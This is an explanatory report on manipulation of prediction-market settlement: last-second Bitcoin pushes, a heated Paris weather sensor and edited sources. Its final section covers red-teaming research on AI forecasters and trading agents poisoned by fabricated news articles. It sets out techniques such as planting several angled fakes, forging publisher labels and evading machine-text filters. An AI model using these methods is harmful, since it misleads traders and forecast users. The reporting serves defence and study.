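A market maker on Polymarket that has sold many "Up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, so it has an innocent reason to buy Bitcoin as a hedge. That purchase might unintentionally push the price high enough for those contracts to pay out.

Dai and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because pushes overturned a third of the bets in which one side cost over 90 cents with ten seconds left. At that point, an ordinary change in the price of Bitcoin barely affects the contract, so the market maker has almost nothing to hedge.

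They also argue that a hedger would buy gradually as the exposure built up. On average, market makers sold more and more "Up" contracts over the window, but net buying of Bitcoin was about zero over the first 215 seconds, and about $1.7 million came in the last ten. This evidence is weaker because the value of a contract that is close to even becomes more sensitive to the price of Bitcoin as the end approaches, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the time left. With ten seconds left it is five times as sensitive as with 250 seconds left, so a careful hedger would also trade a lot at the end. Hedging could therefore account for some of the surge in the close windows, but hardly for the overturned favorites.

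### Who won and who lost

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each wallet (an account identified only by a string of characters). They labeled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five flagged windows and made a total of at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met both conditions. Together they made $8.2 million in the flagged windows and roughly broke even in the other windows. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the flagged windows, and market makers lost $0.6 million.

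This method finds winners, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have won by luck or by using unrelated information. With 243,000 wallets betting, some will do well by chance. Since each of the 821 had to make at least $2,000, the group's total had to be at least $1.6 million even without any manipulation. Breaking even in the other windows doesn't rule out luck, because lucky gamblers would do no better there. Some winners may also have noticed the pushes and bet along with them, without ever buying Bitcoin. The blockchain doesn't show who traded on Binance, so nobody has matched a winning wallet to a push. The $8.2 million is better read as a rough guide to the sums involved than as a measurement of what manipulators took.

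Dai and colleagues also show, in a theoretical model, how an ordinary buyer can lose without trading with a manipulator. Suppose Bitcoin falls early in the window and then somebody who knows its true value buys near the end. Normally the market makers on Binance would take the purchase as a sign that Bitcoin is worth more and raise the price back to where it started. If they suspect that late buyers are often manipulators, they raise it less, and "Up" loses more often. In the paper's numerical example, the contract still costs 50 cents but pays out only 47 percent of the time. Betting on the price of Bitcoin can also make that price a slightly worse estimate of what Bitcoin is worth.

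### Settling on an average

Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. At the end of July, Polymarket announced a change to the five-minute contract. The contract settled on the average price over the last 30 seconds for a week, then on the average over the last 60 seconds from August 14. The starting price also became an average.

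If $p_1, \dots, p_{60}$ are the prices in each of the last 60 seconds, the settlement price is now

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{60}}{60}$$

A trader who lifts the price by 15 dollars for the last ten seconds raises the one-minute average by 2.50 dollars, a sixth as much as before. In the example above, Bitcoin was 10 dollars below the starting price, so the push would no longer be enough. For the same effect, the trader would have to lift the price six times as far, or hold it up for the whole minute while other people sold into the higher price.

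The surge in the last ten seconds fell from 30 percent in the 79 days before the change (May 20 to August 6) to 13 percent in the 79 days after it (August 14 to October 31). After the change, the surge was no longer larger in the close windows, and the price stopped bouncing back. When the favorite had cost at least 90 cents, a push against it now succeeded 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent in other windows.

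Dai and colleagues applied the same profit rule to the 79 days before the change and found 921 wallets, which had made $7.4 million in the flagged windows. In the 79 days after the change, only 323 of these wallets still traded the contract, and together they made $8,000 in such windows. Traders who had merely been lucky would also have stopped winning, because luck doesn't carry over from one period to the next. A better test would be whether the 821 wallets from the spring were still winning in June and July, when the old rule was in force.

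The fall in trading is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how the researchers picked the wallets. People who just want Bitcoin don't care how Polymarket settles its bets, so they had no reason to stop buying in the last ten seconds. Hedgers did have a reason, since most of the average is already fixed by then. The fall in trading therefore doesn't distinguish them from manipulators.

The change also suggests that the method flags many windows without manipulation. Using the same threshold, Dai and colleagues flagged 10.3 percent of windows before the change and 6.2 percent after it, when traders had little to gain from a late push. If those 6.2 percent were ordinary bursts of trading, more than half of the windows flagged before the change may have been ordinary too.

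Dai and colleagues see little sign that manipulators adapted by spreading their trades over the whole minute. Some trading did move to earlier in the minute, but that shift wasn't concentrated in the close windows.

A longer window might also help, because it gives the price more time to move away from where it started. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled by the same rule as the five-minute one, but the surge at its close was only about 7 percent, with no reversal. Window length probably can't explain all of this difference. Typical price movements grow with the square root of time, so the price is about 58 percent as likely to be within reach of a push after fifteen minutes as after five. The fifteen-minute figure also comes from the four months before the five-minute launch, when fewer people may have thought of the trick.

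Other exchanges already settle similar bets in ways that make a last-second push less useful. CME Group's hourly contracts settle on the average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds, weighted by trade size. Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on its index of 100 large companies run for at least a week and settle on the closing auction, which combines many traders' orders into one price.

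## The Paris weather station and other sources that settle bets

Prediction markets also take bets on the weather, which settle on a measurement instead of a price. In early April 2026, Polymarket settled its bets on the daily high in Paris using a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Météo-France, the national forecasting office, runs the station, and pilots and air traffic controllers rely on it. Traders could bet for or against each possible high, such as 18°C or 22°C. On two evenings that month, the station recorded a sudden jump in temperature, and a few traders won thousands of dollars.

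### The evenings of April 6 and April 15

On April 6 the temperature had stayed around 18°C all afternoon. At about 7 p.m. it jumped to 22°C and then fell back, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. A trader called Hoaqin had bet $735 on a warm day and won nearly $14,000, plus another $2,200 for betting that the high would not be 18°C, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. (News reports disagree about whether the main bet was on 21°C or 22°C.)

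The second spike was larger. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the station recorded a temperature of 18.8°C in the late afternoon of April 15. The reading fell to 16.9°C, then jumped to 21.9°C within 12 minutes.

A trader called xX25Xx had bet $119 that the high would not be 18°C, and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). To earn that much, $119 must have bought about 21,500 contracts at just over half a cent each. Other traders therefore put the chance that the high would stay at 18°C above 99 percent, which was reasonable on a cooling evening. (The contract evidently counted a peak of 18.8°C as 18°C.)

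Not every winner needed advance knowledge. A trader called Jiuzhou turned $500 into more than $3,000 by betting on 22°C, which implies a price of at most 17 cents a contract. That is far too much for a bet that looked hopeless, so Jiuzhou may have bought earlier in the day or while the reading was climbing.

The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets. Each day's total was more than double what Paris temperature contracts usually drew that month.

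### What gave the spikes away

Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, reported both spikes to Météo-France. According to Oddity Central's *Gamblers Allegedly Tamper with Weather Station Sensors to Win Polymarket Bets*, people suspected sensor drift (an instrument slowly losing its calibration) after the first spike, and then a maintenance problem. They looked more closely after the second spike.

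The best clue came from Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, which found that no other weather station nearby recorded the April 15 spike. Warm air that raises the temperature by five degrees normally covers a much larger area than one corner of an airport, so the other stations' readings practically rule out a change in the weather, though not a broken thermometer.

The humidity readings help with that. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, noticed that humidity at the station dropped abruptly at about the same time. Relative humidity is the water vapor in the air as a percentage of the most that air can hold at that temperature:

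$$RH = 100 \cdot \frac{e}{e_s(T)}$$

Here $e$ is the pressure of the water vapor in the air and $e_s(T)$ is its maximum at temperature $T$, about 19.2 hectopascals at 16.9°C and 26.3 at 21.9°C. Heating a pocket of air from the lower temperature to the higher one without adding water leaves $e$ unchanged and reduces the relative humidity by about 27 percent, for example from 60% to 44%. A faulty thermometer or a hacker who edited only the temperature would probably have left the humidity reading unchanged. Together, the two clues suggest that something actually heated the air, but only around that station.

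An accidental source of heat, such as an aircraft engine, could in principle produce the same readings. Hallali argues against an accident because the jumps came just when they could decide a bet, and he had never seen that happen naturally in 15 years of work.

The bets are weaker evidence than the readings. Bubblemaps found that xX25Xx's winning $119 bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. But someone who usually bets about six dollars may occasionally put $119 on a long shot, and a bet that size would not stand out in a market that took in hundreds of thousands of dollars. The trader's deletion of the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause looks bad, but an innocent winner might also have wanted to avoid the attention.

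### What is established and what is rumor

Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that the complaint was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the data. It has not said publicly what the physical findings were, but they are the best reason to think that somebody tampered with the instrument.

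The hairdryer story is a rumor. Weather enthusiasts on Infoclimat's forum speculated that somebody had used a battery-powered hairdryer, Polymarket users joked about it, and newspapers picked it up. Others suggested a lighter. Mealha, in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win*, calls the claim unverified despite the headline. Hallali says that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes would raise the reading by several degrees, so the story is physically plausible. According to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*, the sensor was also easy to reach because it stood by a public road.

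On April 19 Polymarket began settling its Paris bets using the station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. It did not cancel the April 6 and April 15 contracts or refund the losers.

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4 and assigned it to the national Office for Combating Cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), published by the French gambling regulator, the ANJ. On July 16, the ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, mainly because the site promoted illegal gambling. It also cited the weather bets and complained that the platform did not verify its users' identities. Without identity checks, it is harder to connect a winning account to a person near the sensor. Polymarket announced on August 21 that it had challenged the block in court, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage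 en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026).

Météo-France told Claims Journal (2026) that the criminal investigation was still open at the end of August. Nobody has yet shown publicly who heated the sensor or whether any of the winning traders was involved.

### One reading sets the daily maximum

If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are a station's readings over a day, these bets settle on

$$M = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

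A single false reading $f$ changes the maximum whenever it is higher than the true maximum, whatever the other readings are. The mean also has a breakdown point of zero, but averaging dilutes a false reading.

If the temperature on April 15 rose by five degrees over 12 minutes and took another 12 minutes to return to normal, the spike added an average of 2.5 degrees for 24 minutes and raised the day's average by 0.04 degrees. The day's maximum rose by 3.1 degrees, from 18.8 to 21.9. If the bets had settled on the average temperature of the warmest hour, the spike would have added one degree to the average for a cool evening hour, and an afternoon hour would probably still have been warmer. Polymarket's switch to an average price for its Bitcoin bets similarly reduces the effect of a brief spike.

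The daily maximum is also convenient for a manipulator because it can only go up. By early evening the day's real high is usually known, so the manipulator knows which number to beat, and the contracts that would win cost very little by then. The manipulator in the earlier example needed 30 bitcoins to push the price of Bitcoin, whereas heating a thermometer takes a household appliance and someone willing to stand next to an airport sensor.

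Changing the station didn't fix this, because Polymarket's rule for June 22, which Struct reproduces, still settles the bet on the day's highest temperature at one station. A better rule would use the median high from several stations. Suppose five stations near Paris have true highs of 18.5, 18.6, 18.8, 18.9 and 19.1. If somebody heats the third one to 21.9, the median moves only from 18.8 to 18.9. However, the bet would no longer be about a particular place, which matters to someone using it to insure against the weather there.

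Kalshi still uses named stations but has changed who checks the readings. Since August 2026 it has settled some weather bets on data from The Weather Company, which runs weather.com. The company's system takes in government observations and data from more than 400,000 personal weather stations. The company compares each reading with nearby stations and with weather models, and rejects physically implausible values. These checks would very likely have caught the jump on April 15.

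It would have more trouble with a small manipulation. Most of Kalshi's temperature contracts cover two degrees Fahrenheit, such as 82–83°F. If the true high is 83°F, raising the reading by one degree (0.6°C) changes the winner, and neighboring stations often differ by more than that on an ordinary day. Personal weather stations are also crowdsourced. Anyone can buy one, so a manipulator could set up a few nearby that matched a false reading and made it look normal, if the company gave them enough weight.

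Weather forecasts have a similar weakness, since they start from the same kinds of observations. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) found that altering less than 0.1 percent of the observations could mislead an AI weather model. The attack spreads small changes over many inputs, so each one is hard to spot by comparing it with its neighbors.

### Rain gauges, maps and reporters

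People tampered with weather instruments for money before prediction markets became popular. A US government insurance program pays farmers when rainfall in their area is below its historical average, whether or not they lost any crops. In 2016 and 2017, two farmers in southeastern Colorado tampered with official rain gauges, for example by covering them, so that they recorded too little rain. They pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to pay about $6.5 million in total, which makes this the best-proven case here. It also shows that a rainfall total is easy to push down, since rain kept out of the gauge is permanently missing from the total.

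Some settlement sources are documents that a person can edit. In November 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by mid-month. The bet settled on an online map that the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, updates daily. On the night of November 15, the map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town, and the bet paid out to those who had predicted the capture. The institute said the edit was unauthorized and removed it by the next morning, but did not say why somebody had made it. A bet is the obvious explanation, but the only evidence for it is the timing.

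Traders can also pressure the person who writes the source. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the *Times of Israel*, wrote that a missile had struck open ground outside Jerusalem. By his account, Polymarket users then pressed him to change the story because a bet depended on whether the missile had landed or Israel had intercepted it. Fabian refused and published the threats he had received, which are the only evidence for the pressure besides his account. Unlike the thermometer and the map, this source didn't change, but a less stubborn reporter might have given in, and a small correction might have gone unnoticed.

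*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) proposes a way to settle bets that need this kind of evidence and interpretation. Paid participants gather the answer, voters back their votes with their own money, and reviewers recheck some results after settlement. The paper proves that manipulation is unprofitable for every market that settles this way. This protects the vote, but it wouldn't obviously protect the evidence voters rely on. Honest voters who looked up the airport's official reading for April 15 would have found 21.9°C and voted accordingly.

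### Market odds as a weather forecast

Weather bets also produce useful information. In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) turned Kalshi's prices into forecasts for seven US cities and compared them with six public forecasts on 7,590 city-days up to August 12, 2026.

The conversion multiplies the midpoint of each temperature range by its price in dollars and adds the results. For example, if 80–81°F costs 20 cents, 82–83°F costs 50 cents and 84–85°F costs 30 cents, the forecast is 0.2 × 80.5 + 0.5 × 82.5 + 0.3 × 84.5 = 82.7°F. In theory, this forecast should be at least as accurate as any public one, because traders can read all the public forecasts before they bet.

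The table shows typical errors (root mean squared errors) in degrees Fahrenheit. The National Blend of Models, from the US National Weather Service, was the most accurate public forecast. The last column compares the market with a weighted combination of all six. Crosier refitted the weights every day using only data from earlier days.

| Time of forecast | Market | National Blend | Market's lead over the Blend | Market's lead over the combination |
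|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour of trading, the day before | 2.44 | 2.70 | 9.8% | 3.1% |
| Evening before | 2.21 | 2.45 | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| Morning of the day | 1.88 | 2.12 | 11.4% | 3.0% |

The market's lead over the combined public forecasts is the fairer measure of what the traders know, since anyone can combine those forecasts. That lead is small, and on the morning of the day itself it is not statistically significant at the usual level. The market did best in places where forecasting is hard, such as Chicago, and had no clear lead in Miami, where the weather changes little.

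Crosier also reports that the National Blend moves four times as far toward the market as the market moves toward the Blend. But the rates are almost the same. The Blend moved 0.042 degrees for each degree of disagreement with the market, and the market moved 0.037 degrees for each degree by which the Blend changed. The factor of four arises because the typical disagreement (1.49 degrees) is much larger than the typical revision (0.43). It also doesn't mean that the Weather Service uses the odds. If traders react sooner to the latest observations, the Blend will drift toward the market when it takes in the same observations later.

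The study measures accuracy against whatever high the settlement station recorded. If a trader had planned to heat that thermometer and bet accordingly, the odds would have moved toward the false reading, and the market would have scored as more accurate than the meteorologists.

Tampering almost certainly doesn't explain Crosier's results. The market's lead in the first hour adds up to about 10,100 squared degrees over all 7,590 days. A day on which the thermometer read 9°F (5°C) too high, and only the market predicted it, would contribute 81. It would take about 125 such days to produce the whole lead, and somebody would probably have noticed. But a grid operator who plans tomorrow's electricity supply around the odds, as Crosier recommends, needs to know how warm the city will be, and on a day like April 15 the odds would forecast the false reading instead.

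### The Weather Company's two roles

The Weather Company now also shows Kalshi's odds in its app and on its website. Its articles disclose that it supplies data for settling Kalshi's bets and may earn a fee when readers open an account through its links, according to *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026). The company therefore has a commercial interest in bets that its own data helps settle. None of the reporting suggests that it has altered a reading, and its business depends on people trusting its data.

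Showing the odds to millions of people doesn't make them self-fulfilling. Unlike the coin in the earlier example, which changed its behavior when the forecast changed, the weather doesn't respond to bets. But a larger audience could affect the reading if it brings in more bets and so makes tampering with a station more profitable. Kalshi's weather and climate trading had already grown by 500 percent in a year and was on course for $1.1 billion annually. Gil describes weather bets as far less open to insider trading than other bets, which is true unless someone is planning to change the reading, because that person has inside information about the result.

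A more serious feedback loop would arise if The Weather Company used Kalshi's odds to make forecasts or to decide whether a reading was plausible. Heavy betting on an outcome would then make a false reading that matched it look more believable. The company says it checks readings against nearby stations and weather models, and doesn't mention using the odds.

Crosier's sample ended when Kalshi stopped using the National Weather Service as its source, so the results don't cover the new source. Outsiders can still compare the new source with the Weather Service, which continues to publish daily highs for these cities. If the two sets of readings started to differ more often on days when a degree decided a large bet, that would be a reason to look at the station.

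## AI forecasters that read fabricated news

Forecasts increasingly come from language models that read the news, and anybody can publish something that looks like news. A retrieval-augmented forecaster is a language-model system that searches for documents and bases its forecast on them. For example, Zhao and colleagues use web-searching agents to nowcast US indicators.

AI forecasts are now good enough for people to act on. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on the site Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. Alexander (2026) judges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters match or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

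### From a question to a probability

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system that they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It answers a yes-or-no question in five steps:

1. Several copies of a language model (agents) receive the question.
2. Each agent searches the news, reads the results and decides what to search for next.
3. Each agent writes down its reasoning and a probability.
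4. A supervisor agent looks for points on which the others disagree, runs a few more searches and settles on one forecast.
5. A formula pushes that forecast away from 50 percent, because language models tend to be too cautious.

A language model has no information about events after its training data end, so an AI forecaster relies heavily on the news. Alur and colleagues measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. On questions taken from prediction markets, their system scored 0.116 without search and 0.085 with it. Adding the market's own odds lowered the score to 0.075. Fabricated articles couldn't mislead a forecaster that didn't read the news, but its error on these questions would be about a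 third higher.

### The attacker who can only publish

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) study an attacker who can only publish articles. The attacker can't see the forecaster's searches and doesn't need to know which model the forecaster uses. The articles contain no hidden instructions to the model and look like ordinary reporting that happens to favor one answer.

The researchers took 500 questions with known outcomes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and forecasting sites. They gave the AI forecasters a library of 17.4 million real news articles but limited them to articles a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date, so that none could reveal the answer. A language model then wrote fabricated articles for each question, and the researchers added these to the library without publishing them online.

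The forecasters ran on small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each one searched with the question and five queries of its own, took the 20 closest articles, rated them for relevance from 1 to 6, summarized the highest-rated ones, and made five forecasts. Its final answer was the median of the five.

A forecast was eligible if it started on the opposite side of 50 percent from the attacker's target. One fabricated article flipped 56 percent of the eligible forecasts, five flipped 74 percent, and ten flipped 89 percent. One forecaster initially gave the cryptocurrency company Tether a 15 percent chance of becoming insolvent in 2025. After five fabricated articles about Tether's finances, the forecast rose to 95 percent. The prediction market stood at 9 percent at the time, and Tether stayed solvent.

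The false claims did not cause all of these flips. Running the same forecaster twice flipped 12 percent of forecasts with no attack. Five balanced articles flipped 30 percent toward yes, because these small models raised their probabilities whenever they had more to read. The slant of the articles therefore accounts for about 44 of the 74 points. Lu and Zhang ran no such control for a single article, so part of the 56 percent also comes from this effect, though probably less than 30 points.

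The forecasters were also weak to begin with. The one that produced these flip rates scored 0.250, the same as if it had always answered 50 percent. Only 15 percent of the questions resolved yes, so always answering 15 percent would have earned a better score of 0.127.

Improving the forecaster did not make it safer. Lu and Zhang told a second version to rely on base rates and to keep at most five highly relevant articles instead of ten. Its score improved to 0.184, but five fabricated articles now flipped 77 percent of its forecasts. The fabrications matched the question's subject exactly, so the relevance check gave them an average of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for real articles. The stricter filter therefore removed mostly real news, and fabrications went from 4.1 of ten articles to 3.7 of five.

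The apparent publisher of the articles made almost no difference. Five articles labeled as coming from major news agencies raised the forecast by 21.5 points, and the same five labeled as coming from obscure websites raised it by 21.2. However, the model made its final forecasts from bullet-point summaries, which may have left out the labels.

### Stronger models and the systems in use

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested the same kind of attacker on five stronger models: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 183 questions about share prices over the next one to five days and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy. For each question, another model wrote one article about an invented event. The articles for the share questions contained no prices or forecasts, so the forecaster had to infer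 what the event implied.

The researchers first placed the article at the top of the five passages a model read. Among forecasts that had disagreed with the article, 82 percent reversed on the share questions and 74 percent on the prediction-market questions. Re-running the model without the article reversed 17 percent of the share forecasts, a high rate because many of them were close to zero, and only 5 percent of the prediction-market forecasts. With the article, political forecasts reversed most often (88 percent) and sports forecasts least often (51 percent).

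A genuine news article put in the same place changed 22 percent of decisions on shares, against 64 percent for the fabrication, so the effect doesn't come merely from adding a document. But the genuine article was an ordinary one that the search had passed over, while the fabrication reported dramatic news directly relevant to the forecast. A true report of equally dramatic news would presumably have moved the forecast just as far, and should have. In one run, a system forecast that Disney shares would rise by 1.4 percent in five days. After finding an invented report of a 2.5 billion dollar fine, it forecast a fall of 2.4 percent, which would have been sensible if the fine had been real.

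Zhang and Stadie then rebuilt two deployed forecasting systems from their published descriptions. The AIA Forecaster, which Stadie had helped design, uses ten agents and a supervisor. xAI's system averages eight independent forecasts from Grok. This time the researchers only added the article to an archive of real news and let each system do its own searching.

The table compares the two designs with a forecaster that searches once. "Found" means at least one agent read the article, and "reversed" is the share of opposing forecasts that ended up on the attacker's side.

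| Questions | Single search: found | Single search: reversed | AIA design: found | AIA design: reversed | Grok design: found | Grok design: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economy | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

The deployed designs found the fabricated article in about 90 percent of runs, which made them much easier to mislead than the single search on politics and the economy. The evidence is weaker for shares, because the single search also reversed 33 percent of its forecasts there. Most of those reversals were noise, since 20 percent of its forecasts reversed even when it hadn't read the article.

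### Why a wider search finds the fake

Suppose one search has a 17 percent chance of turning up the article. If ten agents each made one independent search, the chance that at least one of them found it would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^{10} = 0.84$$

The formula is only a rough guide, because real agents make up to six searches each and their searches overlap, but its estimate is close to the 88 percent that the AIA design reached. A system that searches widely to find real stories will usually find false ones too.

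Varied searches also make a fabricated story more likely to be found, as do varied articles. When Zhang and Stadie put eight versions of the same article in the archive instead of one, the single search found the story in 28 percent of runs, up from 21 percent. Four articles that covered the same invented event from different angles raised the figure from 25 to 59 percent.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) studied agents that write long research reports from the web. For many questions about finances, medicine and products, the agents relied on a small and predictable set of pages that the public could edit. Adding as few as 13 words to one of these pages put the planted content into 38 to 51 percent of answers when the search engine returned the altered text.

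Reading more can dilute the effect of a false article. In the AIA design, the article was one of about 22 passages, compared with one of five in the single search. When the researchers made sure that every agent read it, 54 percent of opposing share forecasts reversed, compared with 80 percent for the single search using the same three models. With Grok 4.20 in the agents' place, the difference nearly disappeared, with 96 percent reversing in the AIA design and 97 percent in the single search.

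The final correction can make matters worse. In the rebuilt AIA design, it replaces a probability $p$ with

$$\frac{p^{\alpha}}{p^{\alpha} + (1-p)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{3}$$

which turns 70 percent into 81. The formula never moves a forecast across 50 percent. But once a false article has pulled the average across, the system reports the wrong answer with more confidence than its agents had.

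### Asking the model whether the news is real

Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models each passage on its own and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98 percent of the fabrications but also 46 percent of the genuine passages. A model's training data doesn't cover events that happened after training ended, so real and invented news about them are both unfamiliar to it.

Such a checker is less useful when false passages are rarer. Suppose a forecaster reads 10,000 passages and one in a hundred is false. The checker would flag 98 of the 100 false passages and 4,554 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 2 percent of its flags would be right. In the experiment, one passage in five was false, and about a third of the flags were right. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which wrongly flagged the fewest genuine passages (20 percent), would be right in only about 4 percent of its flags if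 one passage in a hundred were false.

The models could partly tell false passages from true ones. When the researchers told them that exactly one of five passages was false, the models identified it 94 percent of the time. Comparing passages is much easier than judging one alone, but a forecaster in real use is not told how many passages are false.

Without it, the models hardly questioned what they read, although their instructions warned that evidence might be unreliable. A judge model reviewed the written reasoning behind the forecasts. The invented event was the stated basis for 95 percent of the single-search forecasts, and only 6 percent of them expressed any doubt that it had happened.

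The AIA design's supervisor did better, noting in 29 percent of attacked runs that only one report supported the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But the design lets the supervisor replace the agents' average only when it is highly confident, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. When the system did its own searches, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs. In 11 of those, the change moved the forecast in the attacker's favor because the supervisor's extra searches had found the fabricated article again.

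### Harm that average accuracy hides

Zhang and Stadie compared the single-search share forecasts with how the shares moved. The forecaster got the direction right 48 percent of the time without an attack and 52 percent of the time with the fabricated article, so its average accuracy did not reveal the attack. But accuracy fell from 50 to 15 percent when the article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46 to 86 percent when it pointed the right way.

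The attacker had to choose a direction for each question in advance and was right on 96 of the 183, about as often as chance. Under attack, the forecaster was right mostly when the attacker was, so anybody who traded on its forecasts was in effect betting the way the attacker chose. Only someone who knows which way the attacker pushed can split the results to see this pattern.

The average can hide the damage here because the forecaster did no better than chance and had no skill to lose. An attack on a forecaster with some skill should show up in its score. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, giving the better forecaster five articles against each of its answers doubled its Brier score from 0.184 to 0.372. But articles that pushed every question toward no left the score at 0.177, slightly better than before, because 85 percent of the questions resolved no.

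Profit can hide an attack in the same way. Wang and Saxena fed a simulated trading agent false good news about six stocks every day for two months. The agent traded with $10,000 in capital and another $10,000 in borrowed money. It finished $1,309 ahead of an agent that had not been attacked, mostly because one stock did very well. But it also took more risk, and its largest fall from a peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper.

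### Two fabrications that contradict each other

An attacker may want only to make a forecast useless, not to push it in a particular direction. The obvious method is to publish two false articles that contradict each other so that the forecaster can't decide. Zhang and Stadie tried this on 41 share questions.

A forecast counted as "no call" if the predicted move was too small to act on, which for a single stock meant less than 1.5 percent over five days. Without fabricated news, 68 percent of forecasts were no call. That fell to 30 percent with one false article and 31 percent with two contradictory ones. With two, the model still usually predicted a move large enough to act on, but the attacker no longer controlled its direction. The forecast matched the first article's direction in 44 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent when that article appeared alone.

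In one case, the forecaster expected shares in Texas Instruments to rise by 0.6 percent in five days. The researchers then added an invented supply deal and an invented lawsuit. The forecast became a 4.0 percent rise when the deal was listed first and a 6.5 percent fall when the lawsuit was listed first. Order usually mattered less than in this case, and moving an article to the top made a difference of about nine points on average.

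The models' reasoning mentioned the conflict between the two articles in 83 percent of cases, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction. The instructions may partly explain this, since they required a numeric answer and did not allow a range. A forecaster that also reported its uncertainty might have shown more of it. Averaging over the AIA design's ten agents helped only a little. With averaging, 61 percent of forecasts counted as no call, compared with 76 percent without an attack.

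### Trading agents

False news does more damage when a program trades on it without human approval. Wang and Saxena attacked an agent that decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold one of 15 US shares. Fabricated market information changed the agent's decision 62 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for text that tried to give it new instructions. Much of the work on protecting language models looks for injected instructions, but a false report that a chief executive has been arrested contains none, and the agent is designed to act on such reports.

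For the same reason, no filter that checks only the text can tell the false report from a true one, since a true report of the arrest would use the same words.

The agent responded to signs of credibility. Wang and Saxena used a fabricated report of an arrest that always worked, but it never worked once they removed either the named source or the urgent phrasing. This seems to contradict Lu and Zhang's finding about publisher labels. One difference is that the label sat outside the text, while Wang and Saxena's cues were part of the story. They also tested each wording on only one share, five times, so the result may not hold widely. The agent's sensitivity to these cues offers little protection, because real breaking news has the same features and any competent imitation will too.

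The effect of false information depended heavily on how the agents shared the work. When three analysts reported to an aggregator, which wrote a summary for the trader, false information changed 9 percent of decisions. When the analysts debated for two rounds first, it changed 74 percent, about the same as for a single agent. In the debate, the analysts repeated the false story to each other until it looked like a consensus. Without the debate, the aggregator passed on a cautious summary, and the trader declined to act on it.

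*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more powerful attacker, which learned from the agent's reactions and could also alter the agent's instructions. In simulated Bitcoin trading, 69 percent of the news the agent retrieved was planted, but only 27 percent of its decisions changed. Agents evidently do not always act on the false news they read, at least when the falsehoods are subtle changes to real news and they also see prices.

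*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers altered a single day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text. The trading system's annual return fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.7. The survey also found that few studies of trading agents record which inputs each decision used. Without that record, an operator who suspects an article is false can't tell which trades it caused.

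### Defenses and what they cost

The simplest defense is a publisher allow-list, which admits only articles from approved outlets. Lu and Zhang kept the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their library. Fabrications from obscure websites then flipped 14 percent of forecasts, about the level of noise, and the forecaster was as accurate as before on ordinary days. But the list relied on a publisher label that an attacker could forge, and forging it raised the share of flipped forecasts back to 77 percent. Verifying where an article came from would close that gap, but it wouldn't help against paid press-release services, which a list of respectable sources might well include. Zhang and Stadie point to a fake release about Walmart that went out through one of these services in 2021 and lifted the price of a cryptocurrency by about 30 percent.

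Another method looks for machine-written text, which tends to be predictable. Lu and Zhang removed articles whose wording a language model could predict too easily. This filter caught every fabricated article when set to discard 5 percent of real news. When they had the fabricated articles written in less predictable language, it caught 31 percent, and the rest still flipped 67 percent of forecasts.

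Passage filtering uses a language model to judge each passage alone and discard whatever it considers fabricated. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment on shares, filtering cut reversals from 74 to 23 percent. It removed 99.7 percent of the fabrications, but also 34 percent of the genuine passages and 47 percent of the genuine articles containing fresh news, which a forecaster needs most.

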